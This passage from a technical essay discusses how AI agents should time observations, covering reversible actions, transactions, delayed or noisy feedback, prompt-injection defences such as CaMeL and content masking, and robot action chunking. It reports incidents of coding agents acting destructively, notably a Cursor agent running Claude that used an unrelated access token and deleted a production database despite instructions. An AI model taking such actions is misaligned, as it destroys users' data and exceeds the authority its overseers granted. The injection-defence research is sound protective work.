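2. Can the agent restore the earlier state exactly? Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, give three conditions: a complete record of the earlier state exists, the agent already has permission to write it back, and nobody outside has seen the change or acted on it. If all three hold, the action is reversible at no cost.
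3. If not, can a further action produce an acceptable state at a known price? Cancelling a hotel room for a fee is an example.
4. Does the way back expire? If so, the action is reversible only for a limited time.
5. Is there no way back, or does nobody know of one? Then the developer should treat the action as irreversible. This includes actions that only another person can reverse, because the agent can't count on that person's help.

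The square-root rule still works for the actions in questions 2 and 3, as long as the repair estimate includes reversing the action. If the action can be reversed only for a limited time, the agent also has to observe early enough to reverse it. Suppose a mail service lets a sender recall a message for 10 seconds. By the earlier estimate for GPT-6 Astra, an action takes 3.7 seconds and an observation 7.3. If the agent performs even one more action before observing, it sees the result 11 seconds after sending, too late to recall the message.

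An action's name is often not enough to tell whether the action can be undone. Akamai's *Delete a volume* warns that deleting a volume, a virtual disk on a rented server, is irreversible. At Railway, another cloud provider, users could undo the deletion for 48 hours if they had made it in the dashboard, but not if they had sent it through the programming interface (API). Railway's *Undoable volume deletes* (2026) announced that API deletions could also be undone for 48 hours.

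Whether closing a browser tab can be fully undone depends on the browser and the type of text field. When Waghmare and Sufi reopened closed tabs, Chromium and Firefox restored unsaved text in a plain text box, but Safari did not. None of the three restored unsaved text in a rich-text editor.

Some actions can be undone on their own but not together. Deleting a database is reversible while a backup exists, and deleting the backup loses no data while the database exists, but an agent that does both loses the data. In *When an AI agent makes a mistake in a database*, Kaya, Bozoğlan and Gündoğdu (2026) gave six small open-weight models tasks with hidden hazards on nine database systems. In 215 of the 392 trials with permanent losses, the agent destroyed only a backup copy of the orders table. The original orders survived, but without that backup, the next mistake with them might have been irreversible.

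Reading a private file and then requesting a web page can also have an irreversible result, because the request may carry the file's contents to an outsider. Waghmare and Sufi's software records what the agent has read, and from then on treats any action that could send data out as irreversible unless the destination is on an approved list. They replayed recorded runs of an older model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, including 29 successful attacks that they could trace to a particular action. The software would have paused all 29 actions, while a rule that paused every write would have paused 18. The other 11 were caught because the software treats web requests as possible leaks. Across 1,209 harmless runs, the software would have paused the agent 1,904 times, compared with 1,895 under the simpler rule.

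### When a batch stops halfway

In July 2025, the product manager Anuraag Gupta asked Google's coding agent, Gemini CLI, to move some files into a new folder. According to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1178*, the agent failed to create the folder but carried on as if it existed, and its moves overwrote all but one of the files. This can happen because some move commands rename a file to the destination folder's name if that folder doesn't exist, so each file replaces the one before it.

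Gupta, quoted by dev.ua, argued that an agent should read the file system immediately after every change. In this case, one check between creating the folder and moving the first file would have been enough. The agent could have included that check in a batch, with the remaining actions set to run only if the folder existed.

An agent may also not know how far an interrupted action got. If it charges a customer and the connection drops before the confirmation arrives, trying again may charge the customer twice. Sah, Sah and colleagues (2026), in *UndoBench*, interrupted operations at three different moments and tested several ways of continuing. One was to attach a key, an identifier that lets a service recognise a repeated request and ignore it. These are the percentages of runs that recovered, counting only tasks the agent could complete without the interruption:

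| Method | Before any change | Partway through | After the change, before confirmation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Try again | 77.2 | 0.0 | 43.1 |
| Try again with a key | 77.4 | 0.0 | 46.0 |
| Check, then try again | 76.9 | 25.9 | 75.0 |

Gemini 3.8 Flash and GLM-5.2 worked on four kinds of task. The method made no difference if nothing had changed yet. When the confirmation of an action was lost, checking first was far better because the agent could see whether the action had worked.

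When a batch stopped partway through, the agent recovered in only one task, deploying a cloud service. The check showed that the new service already existed, so the agent skipped that step and finished the rest. In a file-storage task, the check didn't reveal the half-finished upload, and the agent uploaded the data again. In a task using the version-control system Git, a leftover lock file blocked every further attempt. To recover from a half-finished batch, an agent therefore needs to be able to observe the partial result and repair it.

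### Making a longer batch safe

A developer can avoid many half-finished batches by putting the irreversible step last, so that one observation just before it covers all the earlier steps. One way to do this is a dry run, which works out what a batch would change without changing anything. Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* describes a version of this in Railway's dashboard, which collects changes and shows how they differ from the current setup before they take effect.

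A transaction is a group of changes that a system applies in full or not at all. An agent can open a database transaction, make several address updates, read back the names and addresses, and commit the changes only if they match the list. If the warehouse waits for the commit before it sends parcels, a skipped line no longer costs $5 per parcel, because the agent redoes the batch. If each repeated update still costs $0.05, the best batch size rises from one update to four or five.

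The transaction has to stay open until the agent has checked it. Waghmare and Sufi found that one database tool committed each update before returning the result, so a later rollback command had nothing to undo. *Cordon* (2026) sets three conditions for a commit. First, the changes must fit the user's current intentions, the agent's authority and the applicable policy. Second, any effects on outside systems must still be on hold. Third, the software must be able to restore the local state.

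A snapshot, a saved copy of an earlier state, protects private data well, but restoring it can destroy other people's work. Waghmare and Sufi had an agent edit a file, then made a legitimate edit to a separate paragraph. Restoring the snapshot erased the later edit in all four versions of the test. A merge removed only the agent's change by comparing the snapshot with both edits. When both edits affected the same line, the merge left the file alone. Observing the result sooner after the agent's edit leaves less time for such conflicts to arise.

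The software should also confirm that a snapshot exists before it makes a change, and otherwise treat the change as irreversible. An undo button is no substitute for this check. In *Antigravity’s Python rewrite command emptied dozens of source files*, _Z11 reported that one command from Google's coding tool emptied dozens of source files and that Undo failed to restore them, although someone who replied on the company's forum said they couldn't reproduce the fault.

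Some actions are safe to repeat. Setting a customer's address twice has the same result as setting it once, whereas adding $10 to an account twice does not. An idempotency key can make adding the money safe to repeat, but only if the service recognises the key. In Sah and colleagues' full set of 12 tasks, few services did, and agents with keys recovered from a lost confirmation 33.2 per cent of the time. When every service recognised the keys, they recovered 97.2 per cent of the time. Even then, a key can't correct a first payment that went to the wrong person.

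Software can also delay messages until the rest of the batch has succeeded, and reverse earlier steps if a later one fails. *Atomix* (Mohammadi, Potamitis and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that reserves a hotel, a flight and a car, then emails a confirmation. The software makes the reservations immediately because it can cancel them, but holds the email. If the flight reservation fails, it cancels the other reservations in reverse order and discards the email. In a separate test, it sent all 500 valid emails and none of the 500 invalid ones. This works only if the developer has labelled email as irreversible.

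Mohammadi and colleagues also ran tests in a simulated retail service where each tool call had a 30 per cent chance of a fault. With their software, an agent completed 57 per cent of 30 tasks without leaving unwanted effects, while most alternatives achieved between 0 and 7 per cent. Restarting from saved checkpoints achieved 53 per cent, one task fewer, but returning to a checkpoint can't undo an email the agent has already sent.

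Cancelling a reservation is a compensating action, which offsets an effect instead of erasing it. An agent that doesn't know whether a charge went through may compensate by refunding money the company never received. *When Tool Calls Succeed but Workflows Fail* (2026) also describes consequences that remain after compensation. For example, a traveller may have bought a non-refundable train ticket for the trip before the agent cancels the hotel booking. *Tracking State Footprints* (2026) proposes that outside services accept an identifier for the agent's whole task and be able to reverse everything done under it, but most services offer at best keys and compensating actions.

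Restoring the agent's context is easier than restoring the world, as *Revisable by Design* (2026) points out, because the software can delete the latest part of the conversation. But if the deleted part recorded a payment, the agent may pay again. *Rollback the World, Keep the Reflection* (2026) gives agents a tool that returns them to an earlier state with a lesson about what went wrong. The software should also keep a list of the irreversible actions the agent has taken and show it to the agent after every rollback.

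### How an agent deleted PocketOS's database

On 24 April 2026, a coding agent took nine seconds to delete the production database of PocketOS, which makes booking software for car rental firms. Crane's *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing* gives the founder's account. The agent, Cursor running Claude Opus 4.6, was working in staging, a separate environment for tests, when it encountered a credential mismatch. To fix the mismatch, it decided to delete a volume at Railway, found an access token in an unrelated file, and used it to send a single deletion request. PocketOS had created the token to manage web domains and didn't know that it also allowed deletions.

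PocketOS restored a three-month-old backup, and Crane spent the next day helping customers reconstruct bookings from payment records, calendars and emails. Crane wrote that the newer backups were on the same volume and disappeared with it. According to Abdelwahab, who works for Railway, the request also deleted the backups in a way that made them look unavailable to the customer, but Railway keeps separate disaster backups elsewhere. Railway eventually recovered all the data.

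Before sending the deletion request, the agent needed to know whether production used the volume. Observing the result of each action wouldn't have prevented the damage, since that one request did all of it. When Crane asked for an explanation, the agent wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging and hadn't checked whether the environments shared the volume's ID. A model's explanation of its own behaviour is weak evidence of why it acted, but neither company reports that the agent checked.

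The agent should have looked up the volume's ID immediately before the deletion and stopped if production used that volume. Railway's *Manage Volumes with the Public API* described two queries the agent could have used, one that listed a project's volumes and another that returned the details of a volume in a specific environment. The same page warned that deletion was permanent.

The agent might still have ignored the answer, since it had already disobeyed instructions not to run destructive commands unless the user asked for them. It would have been more reliable for software between the agent and Railway to make the query and block the deletion of any volume that production used.

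The right check depends on the mistake. Eleven days earlier, antjanlaban had reported in *Postgress volume lost* that they deleted the wrong volume through the same API. A database had two volumes attached in the same place, and the user deleted the one that contained the production data. The user needed to check which volume held the data. Looking up the environment wouldn't have helped, because both volumes belonged to the same database.

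After the PocketOS deletion, Railway gave API deletions the same 48-hour delay as deletions made in the dashboard, and delayed the deletion of backups too. If that delay had existed in April, checking the result a few minutes after the request would have been early enough to save the database.

### Can agents tell what is reversible?

Checking before irreversible actions only helps if the agent recognises which actions are irreversible. Agents appear to take reversibility into account. In *What LLM Agents See and What Users Say*, agents with a partial view went ahead more often when they could undo the action. But the evidence on how accurately agents tell reversible actions from irreversible ones is less encouraging.

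Waghmare and Sufi compiled a draft register of 536 tools, and one of them then rated a sample with help from an AI system, which proposed most of the ratings. Of 148 ratings, 75 matched the register, 67 were more cautious and 6 were less cautious. The comparison shows how much ratings can differ, but it doesn't measure accuracy, because nobody had verified the register and the reviewer approved most of the proposals in batches. In one case, the AI system classed a browser search tool as harmless because it had missed an option that writes the results to a file.

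Labels written by the tools' developers have similar problems. The Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting models to tools, lets developers mark a tool as read-only or destructive. When Waghmare and Sufi converted these labels into their own classes, the result differed from the register for 118 of 481 tools. Ten tools that the register classed as irreversible were labeled read-only.

A higher success rate also doesn't guarantee more careful actions. Reinforcement learning mainly improved agents' ability to recover from errors, and Zhu and colleagues warn that relying on recovery is especially risky in irreversible financial and database operations, where every step has to be right.

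Waghmare and Sufi's software treats unknown tools as irreversible, because mistaking a reversible action for an irreversible one adds only one unnecessary observation, while the opposite mistake can cost the whole of *L*. If an observation costs $0.02 and the possible loss is $5,000, a reliable check is worthwhile even when there is only a 1 in 200,000 chance that the action is both wrong and irreversible. The agent can still batch many actions, because 62 per cent of the tools in their register change nothing.

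Developers can also replace the agent's judgement with precise rules. *Decision Models as Policy Gates for Coding Agents* (2026) reports that explicit boundaries improve detection and reduce false alarms. Its rules treat emptying the trash as permanent deletion, but not moving a file to a trash folder where the user can recover it.

For the actions that remain, developers should test the recovery method before relying on it. Waghmare and Sufi found that Git's documented method for undoing a commit normally worked, but during an unfinished merge it restored the files and lost the record of the merge. Kaya and colleagues attempted a recovery after the agents' mistakes in each database. With default settings, Cassandra's automatic snapshots reversed every loss in 432 trials when the researchers used them within seconds. On Valkey, 11 per cent of trials ended with original data permanently lost.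 A developer can learn which of these outcomes to expect by practising the recovery, but an agent can't work it out just from knowing that it is about to empty a table.

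## Recognise when feedback is late, noisy or untrustworthy

Looking up a volume's ID before deleting it helps an agent because the answer is current, accurate and comes from a trusted source. Other observations can be out of date, contain random errors, or include text from someone who wants to control the agent. An agent that reacts to such an observation can do worse than one that never looked, even if looking takes no time or resources. This seems at first to contradict a well-known theorem of decision theory.

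### Why free information shouldn't hurt

In 1967, the statistician I. J. Good proved that a rational agent never lowers its expected utility by making a free observation before it decides. Expected utility is the average value of the possible results, weighted by how likely the agent thinks each one is. Torsell (2024), in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, traces similar arguments to an unpublished note by Frank Ramsey, a 1931 paper by Janina Hosiasson and a 1954 book by Leonard Savage.

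By Good's theorem, the earlier formula for the value of looking never gives a negative result. An agent that looks can always choose the action it would have chosen without looking. In *Don't Look Now*, Ahmed and Salow compare this to a government setting taxes state by state. If each state gets the tax regime that raises its income most, the national total can't be lower than under any single regime.

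The proof assumes that observing is free and doesn't affect what the agent's actions will achieve. It also assumes that the agent updates its probabilities correctly and then takes the best action. According to Wheeler, the traditional response to an apparent exception is that it involves a hidden cost of learning.

Ahmed and Salow describe an exception without such a cost. An unmarked clock has one hand, which can point in 60 directions. A quick glance rules out every direction except the true one and its two neighbours. A person can bet that the hand points to an odd number or that it points to an even number. Each bet costs 60 cents and pays $1 if it wins. Before looking, the person gives each bet a 50 per cent chance and declines both. If the hand points to 53, a glance leaves 52, 53 and 54. Two of the three are even, so the person bets on even and loses. The same happens at every position.

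A person who knew which three directions the glance had left open could work out that the true one was in the middle. Ahmed and Salow argue that a glance doesn't provide that knowledge, though they acknowledge that philosophers dispute this. They conclude that people should make an action depend on the answer to a question, and look only when looking is a way to do that.

Machines usually violate the theorem's assumptions more simply, by taking a signal at face value. A controller does this when it treats an old reading as current or a noisy one as exact. Ahmed and Salow note earlier work by Geanakoplos showing that free information can also hurt an agent that makes this mistake.

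### Reacting to an old observation

Suppose a robot hand is *x* millimetres from its path. At each step, the robot moves the hand back by a fraction *g* of the deviation it sees, but its camera images are *d* steps old. Then

*x*(*t*+1) = *x*(*t*) − *g* *x*(*t* − *d*)

The fraction *g* is called the gain. With a gain of 1, the robot tries to correct the whole deviation at once. If the hand has been 10 millimetres off its path for a while when the robot starts correcting, its position changes as follows:

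| Step | No delay | One step's delay | Two steps' delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | −10 | −10 |
| 3 | 0 | −10 | −20 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | −20 |
| 5 | 0 | 10 | −10 |
| 6 | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| 7 | 0 | 0 | 30 |
| 8 | 0 | −10 | 40 |

The first correction is right in every column. But with a delay, the next image still shows the hand 10 millimetres away, so the robot corrects the same deviation again. A one-step delay makes the hand swing back and forth forever, and a two-step delay makes the swings grow.

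Matsunaga, in *The asymptotic stability of xₙ₊₁ − xₙ + Axₙ₋ₖ = 0*, gives the exact condition for the deviation to die out, which other mathematicians had proved earlier. The gain must be above zero and below 2 cos(*d*π/(2*d* + 1)), which is the same as

2 sin(π/(2(2*d* + 1)))

The largest safe gain is 2 with no delay, 1 with a delay of one step, about 0.62 with two steps and about 0.15 with ten. For long delays, doubling the delay roughly halves this limit.

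The robot could therefore correct less at each step, but this is slow. With two steps' delay, the deviation dies out fastest at a gain of 4/27, or about 0.15, and even then it eventually shrinks by only a third per step. The robot could also record the corrections it has already sent and add their expected effects to the old observation. In the table, it would then calculate at step 1 that it had already corrected the 10 millimetres still shown in that observation. This works only as well as the robot can predict the effects of its movements.

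The third remedy is to correct the deviation once, then wait until an observation shows the result. With a two-step delay, the robot would move at most once every three steps. Even if each movement removed only 80 per cent of the deviation, that would be more than the 70 per cent or so that continuous correction at the best gain removes in three steps. However, the robot does nothing about new disturbances while it waits.

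People rely on prediction when a movement is too fast for feedback. The eyes take a few hundredths of a second to jump from one word to the next, while new visual information takes a tenth of a second or more to alter a movement. The brain therefore has to plan the jump in advance and correct any error with another jump.

### Moving, then waiting

People also discover the third remedy for themselves. Ferrell (1965), in *Remote manipulation with transmission delay*, put a delay between an operator's controls and a remote mechanical hand. Without being told to, most operators started waiting to see the result of each movement before making the next. They moved open loop between looks, and Ferrell could use trials without a delay to predict accurately how long they would take.

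If a task takes *T*₀ seconds without a delay and the operator has to wait *N* times for *τ* seconds, it takes about

*T*₀ + *Nτ*

With a 3-second delay, a 20-second task takes 44 seconds if the operator waits eight times, and 32 seconds if longer movements cut the waits to four. The same calculation applies to an agent's batches, where each observation adds a fixed time. Delay slows precise positioning most because the operator can't safely move far between looks.

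In *Determining the Threshold of Time-Delay for Teleoperation Accuracy and Efficiency*, an experiment relevant to remote surgery, participants guided a robot arm along a path with delays of up to 2.5 seconds. In early trials they began to alternate between moving and pausing, so the experimenters had to set a pace and a time limit to prevent this. A remote driver is less free to pause because the car keeps moving. Ji, van den Boom and colleagues (2024) add a similar act-and-wait strategy to the remote operator's control to stabilise the vehicle.

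Signal delay makes it impractical to steer a Mars rover by reacting to each picture. According to Anthropic's *Claude AI Powers NASA's First AI-Planned Mars Rover Drive*, a signal takes about twenty minutes to reach a rover, so an operator would wait at least forty minutes to see the result of a command. *NASA's Perseverance Mars rover completes its 1st drive planned by AI* explains that human planners have instead mapped each day's route in advance, typically with no more than 100 metres between waypoints. NASA defines a waypoint as a fixed location where the rover takes up new instructions.

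On 8 and 10 December 2025, Perseverance followed routes that Claude had planned. Engineers gave the model orbital images and elevation data, and it wrote the waypoints in the command language that human planners use. R&D World reports that before sending each route, NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory ran it through a simulation of the rover, checking more than 500,000 variables. Like a dry run of a batch, the simulation could reveal a mistake in the plan while it was still easy to correct.

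NASA's *Visualizing Perseverance's AI-Planned Drive on Mars* shows how the rover chose between possible paths during the 246-metre drive on 10 December. The planners on Earth were running open loop, but the rover's own software ran closed loop with almost no delay, so it could respond to differences between the simulated and real terrain that the simulation couldn't reveal. A distant planner can go a long time between observations much more safely when something closer to the action can observe more often.

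Software agents face the same problem on a smaller scale when a screenshot arrives before the page has changed. An agent that has clicked Buy should wait for a sign that the click worked, such as a new entry in the order history, before it considers clicking again.

### Trusting a noisy observation too much

An observation can be current and still be wrong. Suppose an agent predicts that a quantity is *x̂*, with an error variance of *P*, then measures it as *z*, with an error variance of *R*. If neither error is biased and the two are independent, the best way to combine them is

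*x̂* + *K*(*z* − *x̂*), where *K* = *P*/(*P* + *R*)

This is the central step of the Kalman filter, a standard method for estimating the state of a machine. The weight *K* is close to 1 when the measurement is much more accurate than the prediction, and close to 0 when it is much less accurate. The variance of the combined estimate is *PR*/(*P* + *R*), which is smaller than both *P* and *R*. Even a poor measurement helps if the agent weights it correctly, as Good's theorem implies.

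With any other weight *K*, the variance is (1 − *K*)²*P* + *K*²*R*. If *K* is more than 2*P*/(*P* + *R*), twice the correct weight, the agent would do better to ignore the measurement. An agent that trusts the measurement completely has a *K* of 1 and a variance of *R*. If *P* is 1 square millimetre and *R* is 9, the correct weight is 0.1 and reduces the variance from 1 to 0.9, while complete trust raises it to 9.

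Errors in an estimate become errors in the world when a robot acts on them. Take the robot hand whose deviation carries over from one step to the next by a factor of *a*. Suppose each step adds a disturbance with a variance of 1, the camera's readings have an error variance of 9, and the robot always makes the movement that would return the hand to its path if its estimate were right. In the long run, the variance of the hand's position is:

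| | Never observes | Trusts each reading completely | Weighs each reading correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| *a* = 0.8 | 2.8 | 6.8 | 2.1 |
| *a* = 1 | Grows by 1 per step | 10 | 3.5 |

With *a* = 0.8, a robot that trusts every reading does much worse than one that never looks, because it keeps moving the hand in response to camera errors. With *a* = 1, the robot eventually needs to observe, but if it starts on the path, it is more accurate for the first nine steps without looking than when it trusts every reading. A developer who sees performance fall with more frequent observation should therefore check how strongly the system reacts to each observation, as well as how often it looks.

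A language-model agent rarely has a variance for what it reads in a screenshot, but a developer can measure how often its checks are wrong. Suppose 20 of 1,000 database entries contain a mistake, and a check flags 90 per cent of the wrong entries and 10 per cent of the right ones. It will flag 18 wrong entries and 98 right ones, so a flagged entry has only a 16 per cent chance of being wrong. If the agent changes every flagged entry, it repairs 18 and spoils 98, which leaves the database with 100 mistakes instead of 20.

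If the agent runs a second, independent check and changes only the entries that both checks flag, about 14 mistakes remain. With a third check, about 6 remain. The checks have to be independent because a model that misreads a blurred digit may misread it again in the same screenshot. It is better to read the stored value directly from the database. It is also safer for the agent to copy a flagged entry again from the original list than to change it to what it thinks is right, because a false alarm then only wastes time.

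### Using a prediction and a correction together

Feedforward can reduce an agent's dependence on late or noisy observations, because it acts on a disturbance before any error appears. Suppose an agent controls the heating in a room and a weather forecast shows that the room is about to cool by 6 degrees. Each extra kilowatt of heating really warms the room by *G* degrees, while the agent's model predicts *Ĝ* degrees. To cancel a disturbance *D*, the agent applies *D*/*Ĝ* kilowatts. This warms the room by *DG*/*Ĝ* degrees, so the fraction of the disturbance that remains is

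|1 − *G*/*Ĝ*|

If *G* is 2 and *Ĝ* is 2.5, the agent adds 2.4 kilowatts, which warms the room by 4.8 degrees and leaves a deviation of 1.2 degrees, or 20 per cent. Feedforward helps even with an imperfect model, as long as the remaining fraction is below 1, which requires *G*/*Ĝ* to be between 0 and 2. If the model has the sign of the effect wrong, or predicts less than half the true effect, the agent makes the deviation larger.

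Underestimating the heater's effect does more harm than overestimating it. A correction based on a threefold overestimate still removes a third of the disturbance, while one based on a threefold underestimate leaves a deviation twice as large as the original, in the opposite direction. An agent that isn't sure how strong its actions are should therefore assume their strength is towards the upper end of the plausible range.

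Feedback can then reduce the remaining deviation. If the agent corrects half of it after each temperature reading, the 1.2 degrees become 0.6, then 0.3, then 0.15. With feedback alone, the same readings would reduce 6 degrees to 3, then 1.5, then 0.75. The combination leaves a fifth as much deviation at every stage without a higher gain, which could make the system unstable when readings are late.

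The model's accuracy still matters when the agent has feedback, because the agent uses the model to decide how much heat each correction needs. If the true effect is twice what the model predicts, a planned gain of 0.4 becomes 0.8. A gain of 0.8 is safe with no delay, but with a delay of two steps it is above the limit of 0.62, and the temperature will swing more and more widely.

A batch of actions followed by a screenshot also combines prediction with feedback. The model fills in most of a form by prediction, then uses the screenshot to correct the rest.

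### Fixing the plan before reading untrusted content

A stranger may have written the text on a web page to influence an agent that reads it, whereas noise on a camera image doesn't depend on what the robot intends to do. When a language model reads such text, called a prompt injection, it may change what the model is trying to do as well as what it believes. Good's theorem doesn't cover this case, because it assumes that the agent keeps the same goals after it looks.

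One defence against prompt injection is to choose the actions before reading anything an outsider could have written. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser et al., 2025) gives the example of a user who asks an assistant to send the day's schedule to their boss. The model first plans two steps, reading the calendar and emailing the result to the boss's address, and software then carries them out. An instruction hidden in a calendar entry can't add a third step or change the recipient, because the model has already chosen both. The instruction can still alter the text of the email, and the plan offers no protection if the user's own request contains the injection.

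A plan can also be a program. In a system called CaMeL, one model writes the program using only trusted information, such as the user's request and the tool descriptions. The program can call a second model to read untrusted text, for example to summarise a message, but that model has no tools. The program can test the results and choose a branch, so the software still runs closed loop, although the planning model runs open loop because it doesn't see those results.

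This can considerably reduce task success. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler et al., 2026) tested teams of agents on 112 tasks about industrial equipment. When every agent used CaMeL, the success rate fell by an average of 21.6 percentage points across five models, and by 13.4 points for the two strongest, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. Most failures occurred because the planner had to commit to a plan before seeing any data. Sometimes a result showed that another action was necessary, but the program had no branch for it. In other cases, an agent couldn't find data for the requested dates and returned data for different ones, and the program continued anyway.

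In a separate test by Peters-Gill and colleagues, CaMeL reduced the share of successful attacks from 12.9 to 0.2 per cent. The remaining attacks succeeded because one agent had included outside text in its instructions to another. When the researchers sent such text through a separate channel that the second agent's planner couldn't read, no attack succeeded. Using the separate channel lowered success on the equipment tasks by a further 3.2 points on average.

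Planning blind is harder still when the agent has to use a screen. Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, had a model write a complete plan for each OSWorld task before anything looked at the screen. To allow for surprises such as cookie banners and failed clicks, the plans averaged 213 lines of code and about 40 branches, and roughly half of each plan never ran. They tested the method on 109 tasks, apparently those that Claude Sonnet 4.5 had completed without it. With the method, the agent completed 28 per cent at the first attempt and 57 per cent at least once in five attempts. The higher figure is relevant only if something can recognise the successful attempt and the failed ones do no lasting harm.

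### When a fixed plan does better

The most encouraging results come from websites where the planner knows in advance what each operation does. Chow, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Securing Web Agents with the Compile-Then-Execute Paradigm*, built an agent called Baya for four test websites. For each site, they prepared a documented list of operations, such as searching for products or adding one to a basket. A model uses the list to write a Python program and tests it against simulated responses, and separate software then runs it on the live site. They compared Baya with agents that chose each action after seeing the last result:

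| Agent | Tasks completed (%) | Influenced by planted text (%) | Time per task (s) | Cost per task ($) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Step by step, browser only | 55.1 | 25.5 | 60 | 0.16 |
| Step by step, browser and operations | 66.7 | 16.2 | 87 | 0.34 |
| Baya | 77.8 | 0.0 | 327 | 0.70 |

The success rates are averages for three models on 581 tasks, and the figures for planted text come from a separate security test. Baya completed more tasks than the agent with the same operations, but took nearly four times as long and cost twice as much. The time and cost don't include preparing the list of operations for each site, which Chow and colleagues did by hand.

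Writing and testing code probably accounts for much of Baya's lead, so the result doesn't show that an agent does better because its planner can't see the website. An earlier version fixed its plan as a structured list of operations, a more limited format than code. Its combined success rate across the four sites was about 59 per cent, below the step-by-step agent's 66.7 per cent. Baya's code might work even better if the model could see the results.

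Baya's planner receives a little feedback when an operation fails. The model receives the error message and can rewrite the program up to three times. The message may report that a quantity is missing, but it mustn't contain a product description, a review or any other text from the site's users. This lets the model correct a mistaken assumption without exposing it to text written by strangers. The safeguard depends on the site's error messages following that rule.

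The step-by-step agent still did better in some cases. With the model GPT-5.6 Luna, it completed 89.3 per cent of tasks on a shop's administration site, compared with Baya's 78.7 per cent. Reacting to the page can be simpler when the page offers a shortcut. An agent in a browser can reorder an item by clicking a button in the order history, whereas a program has to find the customer and the item, create a basket, add the item, supply the address and payment details, and submit the order.

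In *Web Agents Should Adopt the Compile-and-Execute Paradigm*, Piet, Chow and colleagues (2026) examined the tasks in WebArena, the benchmark from which Chow and colleagues took their tasks. They judged that a program fixed in advance could handle every task if each website offered a complete and trustworthy set of operations, and that 81 per cent would need no model while the program ran. They analysed what the tasks require, which doesn't show how often an agent would succeed. They would still let agents react to each result during open-ended exploration, or on sites without such operations.

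### Letting the agent look at part of the page

An agent can also keep looking at the result of every step if software hides the dangerous parts. In *Untrusted Content Masking for Web Agents with Security Guarantees*, Nikolić, Zverev and colleagues (2026) replaced reviews, comments and other untrusted parts of a page with labelled placeholders. If the agent needs to know what a hidden review contains, it sends a separate model a question and specifies a type of answer, such as a number, a date or a yes or no, that leaves no room for a new instruction.

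On ten websites built for the experiment, masking preserved the agents' success rates and raised the typical cost of a task by 5 to 84 per cent. Some tasks became cheaper because the agent had less clutter to look at. Somebody has to mark the untrusted parts of each site correctly, which took 15 to 30 rules per site on three real websites. Masking can also succeed less often than a fixed program. When Chow and colleagues compared the two on 154 tasks in GitLab, a site for managing software projects, masking succeeded on 75.3 per cent and Baya on 92.9 per cent.

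Neither defence guarantees that the information is true. A false review can still lead the agent to buy the wrong product, and a misleading page can make a program take a branch that its author intended for another situation. Foerster and colleagues call this branch steering, and found that extra checks by other models didn't reliably prevent it. The program therefore still needs a check before each irreversible action, and the check should use a source that outsiders can't edit. Before a payment, for example, it can compare the account number with the company's supplier records instead of the invoice.

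For some requests, the planner can't choose the actions in advance. If a user asks an agent to read an email from their boss and do whatever it says, the actions have to come from the email. When a task turns out to need new actions, Chow and colleagues suggest that the agent stop, explain what it has found and let the user update the request. The agent can then write a new program from that request.

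## Choose how much of a planned sequence a robot should execute

Baya's planner gives up observations for security. Many robots also carry out planned actions without observing the results, but they do so because it makes them succeed more often.

Robots that learn by imitating demonstrations often do worse when they replan after every action than when they execute several actions from each plan. They also do worse if they execute too many. This happens even in simulation, where an observation takes the robot no time because the simulator waits while the policy computes. Good's theorem implies that looking at every step should do no harm under those conditions.

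### Success rises and then falls

Chen, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Reconstruction*, tested policies with several combinations of prediction and execution horizon on simulated manipulation tasks, and the robots succeeded most often at moderate horizons. The trend for the execution horizon was the same whether policies produced movements directly or as a series of codes, so it doesn't come from how a policy represents actions. *VLA Knows Its Limits* (2026) reports that success also rises and then falls with longer execution horizons in vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and a written instruction into movements. When such a model predicted only 10 actions, it was usually best to execute all 10, so the fall may not appear if the prediction horizon is short.

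The best execution horizon varies by task. *PACE* (2026) tested every horizon from 1 to 50 on six tasks, with 300 attempts at each. The best horizon was 8 for stacking two bowls and 37 for emptying a bin, while horizons of 7, 9 and 32 tied for grabbing a roller. These numbers are approximate. At a success rate of 90 per cent, 300 attempts give a standard error of 1.7 percentage points, so which of the 50 horizons scores highest depends partly on chance.

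This pattern is mostly specific to imitation learning. Zeng and colleagues point out that in reinforcement learning and model predictive control, the best robot policies replan as fast as they can.

### How a chunking policy learns and runs

A developer records demonstrations as a series of observations and actions, often 10 to 30 per second. For each moment *t*, the training data pairs the latest observations with the next *H* actions, where *H* is the prediction horizon:

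(*oₜ₋₁*, *oₜ*) → (*aₜ*, *aₜ₊₁*, …, *aₜ₊H₋₁*)

The chunks overlap, so with *H* = 15, most recorded actions appear in 15 chunks, once as the first action, once as the second, and so on. The policy therefore learns to predict the same action from observations taken at 15 different times.

Many chunking policies, including Chi and colleagues' Diffusion Policy, learn by removing noise. During training, the software mixes random noise *ε* into a recorded chunk *A*, and a neural network estimates the noise from the mixture, the noise level *j* and the observations *O*. Training reduces the squared error

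|*ε* − *ε̂*(*αⱼA* + *σⱼε*, *j*, *O*)|²

where *ε̂* is the network's estimate, and *αⱼ* and *σⱼ* set the proportions of the mixture. When the robot is running, the policy starts with pure noise and removes it in a few passes, which leaves a chunk similar to what a demonstrator did in a similar situation.

The execution horizon isn't used in training, so a developer can run one trained policy at any horizon up to *H*. Plotting the policy's success rate at each horizon gives what Zeng and colleagues call the success-horizon curve.

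### What could explain the rise

Researchers have proposed several explanations, which predict different things:

| Explanation | Why executing several actions would help | What should happen if it is right |
|---|---|---|
| Less compounding error | The policy makes fewer decisions in unfamiliar situations | More data or expert corrections should favour short horizons |
| Consistency over time | The robot keeps to one of several possible movements | Choosing each action separately should do worse |
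| Better internal representations | Predicting many actions teaches the network more about the task | The benefit should remain when the robot executes only one action |
| Demonstrators who act on memory | A chunk carries over intentions that the policy can't see | Memoryless demonstrators, or a longer history, should favour short horizons |
| Implicit ensembling | The robot draws on predictions from observations of different ages | Mixing those ages in some other way should work as well |

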